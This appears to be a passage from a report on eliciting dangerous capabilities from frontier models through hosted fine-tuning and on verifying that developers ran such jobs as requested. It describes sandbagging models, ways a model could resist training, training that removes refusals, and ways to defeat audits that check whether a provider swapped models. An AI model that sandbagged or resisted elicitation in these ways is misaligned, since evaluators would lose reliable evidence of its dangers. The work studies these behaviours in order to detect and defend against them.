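The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The blue team had suspected Oak before receiving training access, but ran out of time to train it on a hacking demonstration. The team trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the exercises, and lowered its estimated probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93 to 49 per cent. A later analysis found that training on one demonstration of a hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. Failure to improve is therefore useful evidence against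 sandbagging only if the training and test tasks are of the same kind.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train on the test task, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The institute could do the same by writing a few extra laboratory questions for training.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

It is also hard to tell where Oak's improvement came from. The password raised its score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, while training raised it by 35. The 22-point difference may reflect something the demonstration taught Oak, or ability that the password failed to unlock. Oak often failed these exercises by calling its tools incorrectly, and the demonstration contained correct calls. Training on those calls could have both stopped deliberate mistakes and corrected genuine ones.

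Whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or uncovered one it already had matters for some threats but not others. A thief with the weights can use a newly taught skill as easily as an old one, so the institute should count the whole improvement. Adversaries who can only write prompts might be able to use a skill that the institute uncovered, but not one that it taught to a private checkpoint.

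The best way to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) made this comparison with small models that wrote stories. Some were fine-tuned until they could no longer handle stories with a twist, then trained on such stories again. A control model, whose original training data had no twists, was trained on the same stories. The models that once had the skill relearned it from far fewer examples than the control model needed, and ended with a lower loss. Fast learning is therefore a sign that fine-tuning has uncovered an existing skill.

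The institute can't remove laboratory knowledge from the developer's original training, but it could ask to train an older, weaker model on the same file. Suppose the new model rises from 20 to 60 per cent while the older one, also starting at 20, reaches 28. The file's content can explain about 8 points of improvement in the older model. Most of the new model's additional 32 points may come from knowledge it already had, but they could also reflect faster learning. To check, the institute could train both models on an invented procedure that neither can have seen. If they learn it equally fast, prior knowledge is the better explanation for the gap on the original file.

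It is also useful to test the model on facts that are absent from the training file. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, and tested it on 379 terms that had been left out. After 20 passes through the training data, the model's answers for 22 of these terms (5.8 per cent) had changed from wrong to right. The original model had already shown partial knowledge of most of the 22. The model also lost some of its earlier knowledge during fine-tuning, so a long run can hide one ability while bringing out another.

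The institute could also train on answers that contain no new skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the weak model they were imitating, performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers probably could not have taught the locked models to outperform the weak one. In the unlearning experiments, the speed of recovery also suggests that most of the knowledge had survived. A model that had never learned biology would have been the proper control, especially because the attackers trained on biology papers.

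### OpenAI's imitation of a well-funded attacker

A well-funded adversary would try to add new skills to a model as well as exploit its hidden ones. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b is the most detailed public attempt to match such an adversary. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

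They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from several specialist datasets. In early tests, debugging laboratory protocols was the skill furthest below expert level, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss-120b to find them.

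The trained model improved substantially on many biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse than o3 on the rest of OpenAI's biology tests. Despite the extra data, it fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, a task close to the institute's test. This result suggests that examples of mistakes don't easily turn a model into an expert at finding them.

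Training for hacking achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and without hints the model solved none of the tests on simulated networks. Training on successful solutions from a stronger model, or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four points. The original model hadn't refused hacking tasks, and most of the remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

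OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model had not reached the High level in either field. This is good evidence about what an attacker with similar data could have done in mid-2025. The imagined attacker could spend almost as much on fine-tuning as OpenAI had spent on the original training, which took 2.1 million chip-hours and would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

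The match is weaker for data and tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the results further. But they found that o4-mini, which had no such filtering, performed about as well on biology after the same training to reduce refusals. This suggests that restoring the filtered documents would not have easily improved performance, though the two models also differed in other ways.

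Later attackers will also have better methods. Redwood Research points out that no red team can match all the research that will follow a release, and recommends repeating the test as methods improve. Retesting helps with a closed model, because the developer can strengthen its safeguards, but it comes too late once the weights are published.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few outsiders have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work. Hosted training would supply the infrastructure. A small institute might still lack the expertise to run reinforcement learning at this scale, but it could contribute biology data that OpenAI didn't have.

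### What a failed run rules out

Suppose the institute gives its tuned checkpoint 200 independent tasks and the checkpoint fails all of them. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The institute can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the checkpoint succeeds at most about 1.5 per cent of the time on tasks of this kind. Twenty attempts at each of ten tasks would not justify the same claim, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

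Even a rate of 1.5 per cent may be too high if the adversary can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.1 per cent, the institute would need about 3,000 failures in a row. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this was feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

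The limit of 1.5 per cent applies only to the checkpoint that the institute tested. If the learning rate was too low, a better run on the same data might produce a checkpoint that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Asking the first checkpoint more questions would not reveal this, so the institute also has to vary the training. By the same formula, ten failed runs would limit the share of successful runs to about 26 per cent, but only if the adversary picked settings at random from the same range, and a real adversary would look for the best settings.

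The institute would learn more by measuring how scores change as training increases. It could use 125, 250, 500 and then 1,000 examples, and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. If scores level off well before the largest run, an adversary with somewhat more data would probably not do much better. If scores are still rising at the largest run, the results apply only to an adversary with 1,000 examples.

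METR's elicitation guidelines help evaluators decide how to count failures that a little more work might fix. They recommend at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then improves the model on practice tasks, measures it on separate test tasks, and reads every test run that fell short.

| Type of failure | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a software bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
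| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time | Fix it on the practice tasks and count later cases as failures, or treat it as spurious |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks and count what remains as a failure |

A refusal counts as a success because an adversary could probably remove it with a small amount of training. The guidelines also ask evaluators to try their whole procedure on a model they understand, and to declare that they know of no easy way for another team to do much better.

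METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as expected. The guidelines aim to estimate what moderate effort could achieve. To account for a thief with millions of dollars, the institute would need to add a safety margin or do a much larger training run.

### Whether the model resisted

A model would need a reason to resist training, and tests of dangerous abilities may provide one. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers trained models on invented documents in which a developer further trains any model that scores too high on dangerous tasks, so that it can no longer help anyone. They then checked whether the models failed questions they had answered correctly under ordinary conditions. They concluded that a model might sandbag if it believes oversight is effective.

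Supervised fine-tuning seems difficult for a model to resist, because the loss penalises any departure from the demonstration, but Redwood Research describes one way a model could do it. Models can often tell whether they wrote a piece of text, so a model could learn to continue demonstrations written by others well while still sandbagging when it writes the whole answer itself. To prevent this, the evaluator could build demonstrations that switch unpredictably between the model's own text and a human's. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) and related research examine whether a model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the successful behaviour that training would otherwise reward.

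Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures. A model may do a task best in ways no human would, so training it to imitate human experts could make it perform worse. For example, AI agents in one research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could also disrupt a reasoning model's thinking. Evaluators could mistake such a failure for resistance or a lack of ability.

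The institute can test its training procedure with a positive control. It would use one hosted job to password-lock a copy of the model, and a colleague who doesn't know the password would then run the planned elicitation job on that copy. If the job can't recover an ability that the institute hid, its failure on the original model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the institute knows that its data and settings are good enough to undo at least this kind of lock.

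There is little direct evidence on this point for the newest models. The 2026 experiments with locks used open models, and Anthropic's published check on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on reading transcripts. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, even though some transcripts came from a helpful-only version. This is more reassuring about clumsy sandbagging than about subtle sandbagging, because Taylor and colleagues' blue team read many of Cedar's transcripts and concluded that it was the only model safe to deploy.

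### Whether a helpful-only model is enough

A developer could reasonably ask why evaluators need to train a model if they have a helpful-only version and enough time to write good prompts. Redwood Research sets out the argument. A model may underperform because it dislikes harmful tasks or imitates an average human, but the broad training that makes it helpful-only would remove these habits because they would show up there too. The main exception is sandbagging on a few carefully chosen tasks, which would give the model an oddly uneven set of abilities that evaluators might notice. If it sandbagged on many tasks to look more consistent, the developer's engineers would probably train the habit away while trying to improve the model.

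The gpt-oss experiment supports this argument. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and an evaluator with a helpful-only model and good tools gets both without any training. Months of training the model to hack might have added almost nothing. A helpful-only model also works for every test, whereas fine-tuning takes time that an evaluator with three weeks of access may not have. Charnock and colleagues add that helpful-only models give evaluators a better idea of the upper limits of dangerous ability, and that reading a model's reasoning can help them tell apparent underperformance from a real limit.

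This argument is strong when the adversary can only write prompts and there is separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. But part of that evidence has become weaker. Redwood Research thought that models of the time could barely reason about deceiving a test, while Anthropic's own measurements indicate that later models sometimes recognise tests without mentioning it.

Training against refusals also doesn't reliably remove sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models this way, refusals fell almost to zero but test scores generally dropped. Training on a single demonstration of the test task did remove the sandbagging. Earlier studies had more success with training against refusals, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the test questions.

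A helpful-only model also can't show how much capability an adversary could add by fine-tuning on specialist data. OpenAI had to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to learn that doing so added little to its hacking ability, and the result may not hold for a newer model or better data. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that a helpful-only model ideally reflects full capabilities, but that better prompts or tools can sometimes improve its performance further. It adds that developers may have to build such a model specially for the evaluation, so its quality depends on how well they do it.

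The institute should therefore start with the helpful-only model and use good prompts and tools. If the model already proves dangerous, the institute can stop there. If it appears safe, a small fine-tuning job with a few demonstrations of each kind of task can check whether the model is sandbagging or misunderstanding the task format. The institute needs larger, more expensive runs only if a plausible adversary could also train the model.

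## Checking that a hosted training job was run as requested

The institute can't watch the training happen, so it has to take three of the five premises of credible elicitation largely on trust: that the developer trained the right model, that it applied the data and settings unaltered, and that it will let the institute report the result in full. Any of them can be false because of a mistake, a limit nobody mentioned, or bad faith.

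| | Mistake | Undisclosed limit | Bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model | An engineer starts the job from last month's version | The service trains a compressed copy to save memory | The developer supplies a weaker model so that the test finds less |
| Data and settings | A software bug cuts off the end of long examples | The service lowers any learning rate above a ceiling | The developer removes the most useful examples |
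| Full reporting | A reviewer redacts a setting without realising that readers need it | The contract bars results on some models | The developer calls an embarrassing finding a trade secret |

Mistakes and undisclosed limits are probably much more common than bad faith. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the answers. The test couldn't show why the other companies' answers differed, but companies often compress models to save money, and some may have set up their software wrongly. An evaluator should expect problems of this kind first, and they are also the easiest to find from outside.

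### Invented facts

The institute can hide facts in its training file that the model couldn't have learned anywhere else. For example, it could invent a "Harrow protocol" with a pause of 4,719 seconds and mention the pause in several differently worded examples. After training, the institute asks the tuned checkpoint how long the pause is. If the institute plants ten facts, each a random four-digit number, a model that only guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of getting any right. Two or three correct answers leave little doubt that the checkpoint learned from the file.

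Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this called vTune in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*. They added a trigger phrase to the end of some questions and an unusual signature phrase to the start of the matching answers, changing fewer than 1 per cent of the examples. They then checked whether the trained model produced the signature when given the trigger. The method worked on open and closed models, including GPT-4. The odds of a model producing the signatures so often without the training were around 1 in 10⁴⁰.

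*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes another method, which marks documents with invisible characters and leaves the visible text unchanged. It detected the use of marked documents 96.7 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. However, a service that strips unusual characters from uploads could fail this test even if it trained on every document.

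A pass shows that the developer trained on at least some of the file and that the institute is querying the resulting model, but not whether the developer used the rest of the file. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, object that vTune only catches a provider that skips the training completely. The institute can partly solve this by planting separate facts in each kind of example, so that it notices if one kind is missing. Even then, the institute learns little from a pass about the learning rate and nothing about which model the developer started from.

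A model may also fail to recall the facts because the file didn't repeat them often enough. The institute should first train an open model on the file to find out how many facts to expect the hosted model to recall.

### Loss curves

The length of the loss curve, which records the loss as training proceeds, can show whether the run used all the examples. If the service reads 1,400 examples three times, in groups of 20, the curve should cover 210 updates. If it covers only 180, the run used 1,200 examples.

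The institute can check both ends of the loss curve if the endpoint returns log-probabilities for text the institute supplies. Suppose the job record shows the validation loss falling from 1.62 to 1.10. The institute runs the same validation examples through the untuned model and gets a loss of 1.62, which suggests that the job started from the right model. It then runs them through the supposedly tuned checkpoint and gets 1.62 again. The training probably worked, but the name the institute received points to the untuned model.

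If both ends match, the institute has good evidence that the curve belongs to the two models it can query. It can be less sure of the middle, because the developer produces the curve and could invent that part. The loss may also have fallen only because the model picked up the experts' writing style, not because it learned to diagnose mistakes.

### Repeats and changed settings

A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Repeating the job with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. If three runs raise the score by 1, 6 and 2 points, a 3-point difference between two training files could easily be due to chance. If the checkpoints from all three runs give identical long answers, the service may have reused a stored checkpoint instead of training again.

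Consistent results across repeated runs make a one-off fault, such as a crash halfway through training, unlikely. They don't rule out a fault that affects every run in the same way. For example, a cap on the learning rate would produce equally weak checkpoints in every run.

To find a ceiling on a setting such as the learning rate, the institute has to vary the setting and check whether training changes. Over the first few updates, the drop in loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the institute requests rates of 1e-5, 2e-5, 4e-5 and 8e-5 and the loss drops by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the service is probably limiting the rate to 2e-5. These runs can be very short, so the check takes little compute.

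### The same job on an open model

The institute can fine-tune an open model on its training file, using its own computers. If the score rises by 12 points, as it did with similar files, the examples and settings are good enough to train that model. A closed model may still need different settings, particularly if it is much larger.

The developer could also load the open model into its own training service, as OpenAI could with gpt-oss-120b. If the job raises the score by 12 points on the institute's computers and only 3 on the developer's, the developer's service has probably changed something. If the two results agree, the service handles ordinary jobs correctly, but it may still limit the closed model in ways it doesn't limit the open one.

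### Comparing the hosted model with the deployed one

The institute can check whether a job starts from the deployed model by requesting one with a learning rate of zero, or as near to zero as the service allows. The resulting checkpoint should behave just like the starting model, so it should give the same kinds of answers as the deployed model if the developer started from that model. An ordinary tuned checkpoint can't be used for this comparison because training should have made it different from the deployed model.

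A hosted model and an evaluator's own copy of it won't give exactly the same answers, so the evaluator has to compare them statistically. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services for two open models and to their own copies, always taking the most probable next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

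Gao and colleagues' test uses only text. It collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Its measure of difference is

D = a₁₁ + a₂₂ − 2a₁₂

where a₁₁ is the average number of matches between two answers from the first source, a₂₂ is the same for the second source, and a₁₂ is the average between an answer from each. If answers from the same source match at 12 positions and answers from different sources at 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models D should be close to zero. To decide whether 6 is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often D comes out as high.

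With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4 per cent of the time. When the provider swapped in a different model, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75 per cent. When Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 updates. It could detect training on computer code even from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. An audit cost less than a dollar.

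Later studies found ways to defeat such tests. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a compressed version and the rest from the genuine model, the test detected the mixture no more often than it raised false alarms. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy in earlier work, but they did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed version. Asking a model for its name also failed, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

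Some substitutions that are hard to detect would barely affect the institute's results. Compressing Llama-3 70B lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent. Compression can affect smaller models more, and it lowered Llama-3 8B's score on a set of maths problems from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent. Randomly mixing in a weaker model's answers also has a limited effect. If the real model would score 60 per cent and the weaker one 20, replacing a fifth of the answers lowers the score to 52 per cent.

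A developer could do much more damage by sending only the hazardous questions to the weaker model. Comparing answers about Wikipedia articles would not expose this, so the institute should also use prompts close to its real test. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise known test questions and answer them with the genuine model, so the institute should write new prompts and query the deployed model through an ordinary customer account.

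Log-probabilities are more sensitive to changes in a model than text is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that they can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones, so it works on closed models and would let the institute check that nobody changed the model during a test. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned log-probabilities.

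Most of the other recent methods require a copy of the genuine model, which the institute doesn't have. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a copy on the auditor's own computer, using queries that don't look like an audit. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for differences in sampling settings and hidden instructions among honest services. One audit takes 200 requests and costs under $0.16 in charges, but the auditor then has to score the answers locally.

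For a closed model, the institute can only compare one of the developer's endpoints with another, or with the same endpoint at an earlier date. A pass makes it likely that both serve the same model or a very similar one. An unreleased model has no deployed version to compare with yet, so the institute should save its samples and make that comparison after the launch. If the job starts from a helpful-only version, the answers should differ from the deployed model's, so the institute has to rely more on the developer's records.

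### A run that yields no improvement

Suppose the untuned model correctly diagnoses 22 per cent of 500 laboratory mistakes and the tuned checkpoint 23 per cent. Chance alone could produce a gap of five points, so the institute has found no improvement. This result has several possible explanations, each with different signs.

| Explanation | Invented facts | Loss curve | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
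| No latent skill | Recalled | Normal | Better data also fails, although the same procedure recovers a skill that the institute hid in a copy of the model |
| Poor data | Recalled | Normal | Better examples raise the score |
| Capped learning rate | Few recalled from any kind of example | Falls slowly | Requesting a higher rate changes nothing |
| Filter dropped examples | Missing from one kind of example | Too few updates | The score rises when the developer turns the filter off |
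| Wrong starting model | Recalled | Starts at the wrong loss | A checkpoint trained at a rate of zero differs from the expected model |
| Wrong checkpoint served | None recalled | Normal | The served model's loss doesn't match the end of the curve |

To check that the job was run as requested, the institute had added 400 diagnoses of ordinary laboratory mistakes to its 1,000 hazardous ones and planted 20 invented facts in each group. It asks about these facts first because doing so takes only 40 questions. The checkpoint answers correctly on 18 facts from the ordinary examples and 3 from the hazardous ones. The untuned model would have answered none correctly, and a capped learning rate would have affected both groups.

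The loss curve supports this. It covers 75 updates instead of 210, which corresponds to 500 examples, so about 900 were not used in training. The institute reports this to the developer, whose engineers find that they had approved the exemption from the content filter but never applied it to this job. They run the job again with all 1,400 examples, and the score rises to 34 per cent. Without the planted facts, the institute might have concluded that the model had no hidden skill.

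The hardest case would be when the checkpoint recalls nearly every fact and the curve is the right length and matches at both ends. The service then probably ran the job as requested, and either the data is poor or the model lacks the skill. The institute could ask experts who didn't write the examples to check a sample of them, and could pay a second group to write new ones. If the new examples also fail, and the institute's procedure does unlock a skill deliberately hidden in a copy of the model, a lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation. It is never certain, because someone might still write better examples, and the model may have resisted the training in a way that the copy did not.

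### What only the developer can supply

Outside checks can show that something went wrong, but they often can't identify the exact model or settings. To identify those, the institute needs four things from the developer.

The first is a fixed model identifier, preferably a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file of weights. The hash changes if even one weight changes, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the weights. A product name isn't enough, because a company can update the model behind it. Jin and colleagues' auditing method assumes that the provider publishes a hash of the base model. The hash doesn't by itself prove which model answered a question, but it commits the developer to a claim that an auditor with server access could check later.

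The developer should also digitally sign a record of each job. It would contain the hashes of the starting model, the training file and the finished checkpoint, along with the settings applied, the software version and the number of examples used. The institute can hash its own copy of the training file and immediately compare the result with the recorded hash. The signature prevents either side from altering the record unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true.

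Before the job starts, the developer needs to tell the institute the highest learning rate and adapter rank the service allows, the length at which it cuts off an example, and what the filters reject. If the developer worries that publishing its filter rules would help attackers, it can give the institute a list of the rejected examples instead.

Finally, a senior employee of the developer should attest in writing that the starting model is the one the developer intends to release, and that nobody gave the institute's account special treatment beyond what the two sides agreed. If the model differs from the planned release, the employee should explain how. This doesn't stop a determined liar, but it makes one person responsible for checking, which should catch some honest mistakes.

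*Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware could eventually replace some of this trust, but Jin and colleagues consider existing approaches impractical for large models. For now, the institute should combine the developer's records with outside checks, because a false record would then have to match test results that the developer can't fully predict.

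### What the evaluator may publish

An accurate result can still mislead readers if the evaluator can't disclose the conditions that produced it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its embedded work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo has already used this right. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the company's models can act against users. Readers who didn't know this could wrongly take an inconclusive report as reassuring.

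Transluce has a similar but more limited protection. OpenAI can see its report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee receives the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management has a chance to notice an unreasonable redaction, though the public still has to trust the committee to act.

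A developer could treat a hosted training job's learning rate or adapter rank as confidential, but readers need both to judge a failed run. The institute and the developer should therefore agree, before the first job, on a list of facts that the developer may not redact and a deadline for the developer's review.

Existing guidance helps only partly. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends publishing the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It limits detailed methods to trusted networks and keeps training data private. Keeping the data private is sensible, but the basic training settings belong in the public report because they would help an attacker very little without the data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department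 (ISED), notes that disclosure practices vary among evaluators and proposes common principles to make results easier to compare.

A public report on a hosted training job should disclose at least:

- the model identifier, the version's relation to the released model, and whether it was helpful-only
- the training method, the number of examples submitted and used, the number of passes, the learning rate, and the adapter's rank and placement
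- every known cap and filter, and any request that the developer refused
- the number of jobs run, including failed ones, and how the evaluator chose which to report
- scores before and after training, with their margins of error
- the outside checks and their results, and which facts rest only on the developer's word
- who paid for the work, who reviewed the report, and what kinds of information the developer removed

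The institute's first run shows why the second item matters. The job used only 500 of the 1,400 examples submitted, so it would have been false to report that "fine-tuning on 1,400 examples produced no improvement." Reporting both numbers would have warned readers not to rely on the result.

The conclusion should also be specific. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's particular safety claims. If the developer claims that fine-tuning can't give the model a dangerous level of laboratory skill, the institute should say whether its evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or can't settle it. With an undisclosed filter or an unexplained mismatch in the loss, the evidence couldn't settle the claim, even if every score was low.

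*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that they lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The model identifier makes this easy to do for a hosted job. If the released model has a different hash, readers will know that the institute tested another version, and the developer will have to explain what changed or let the institute run the job again.
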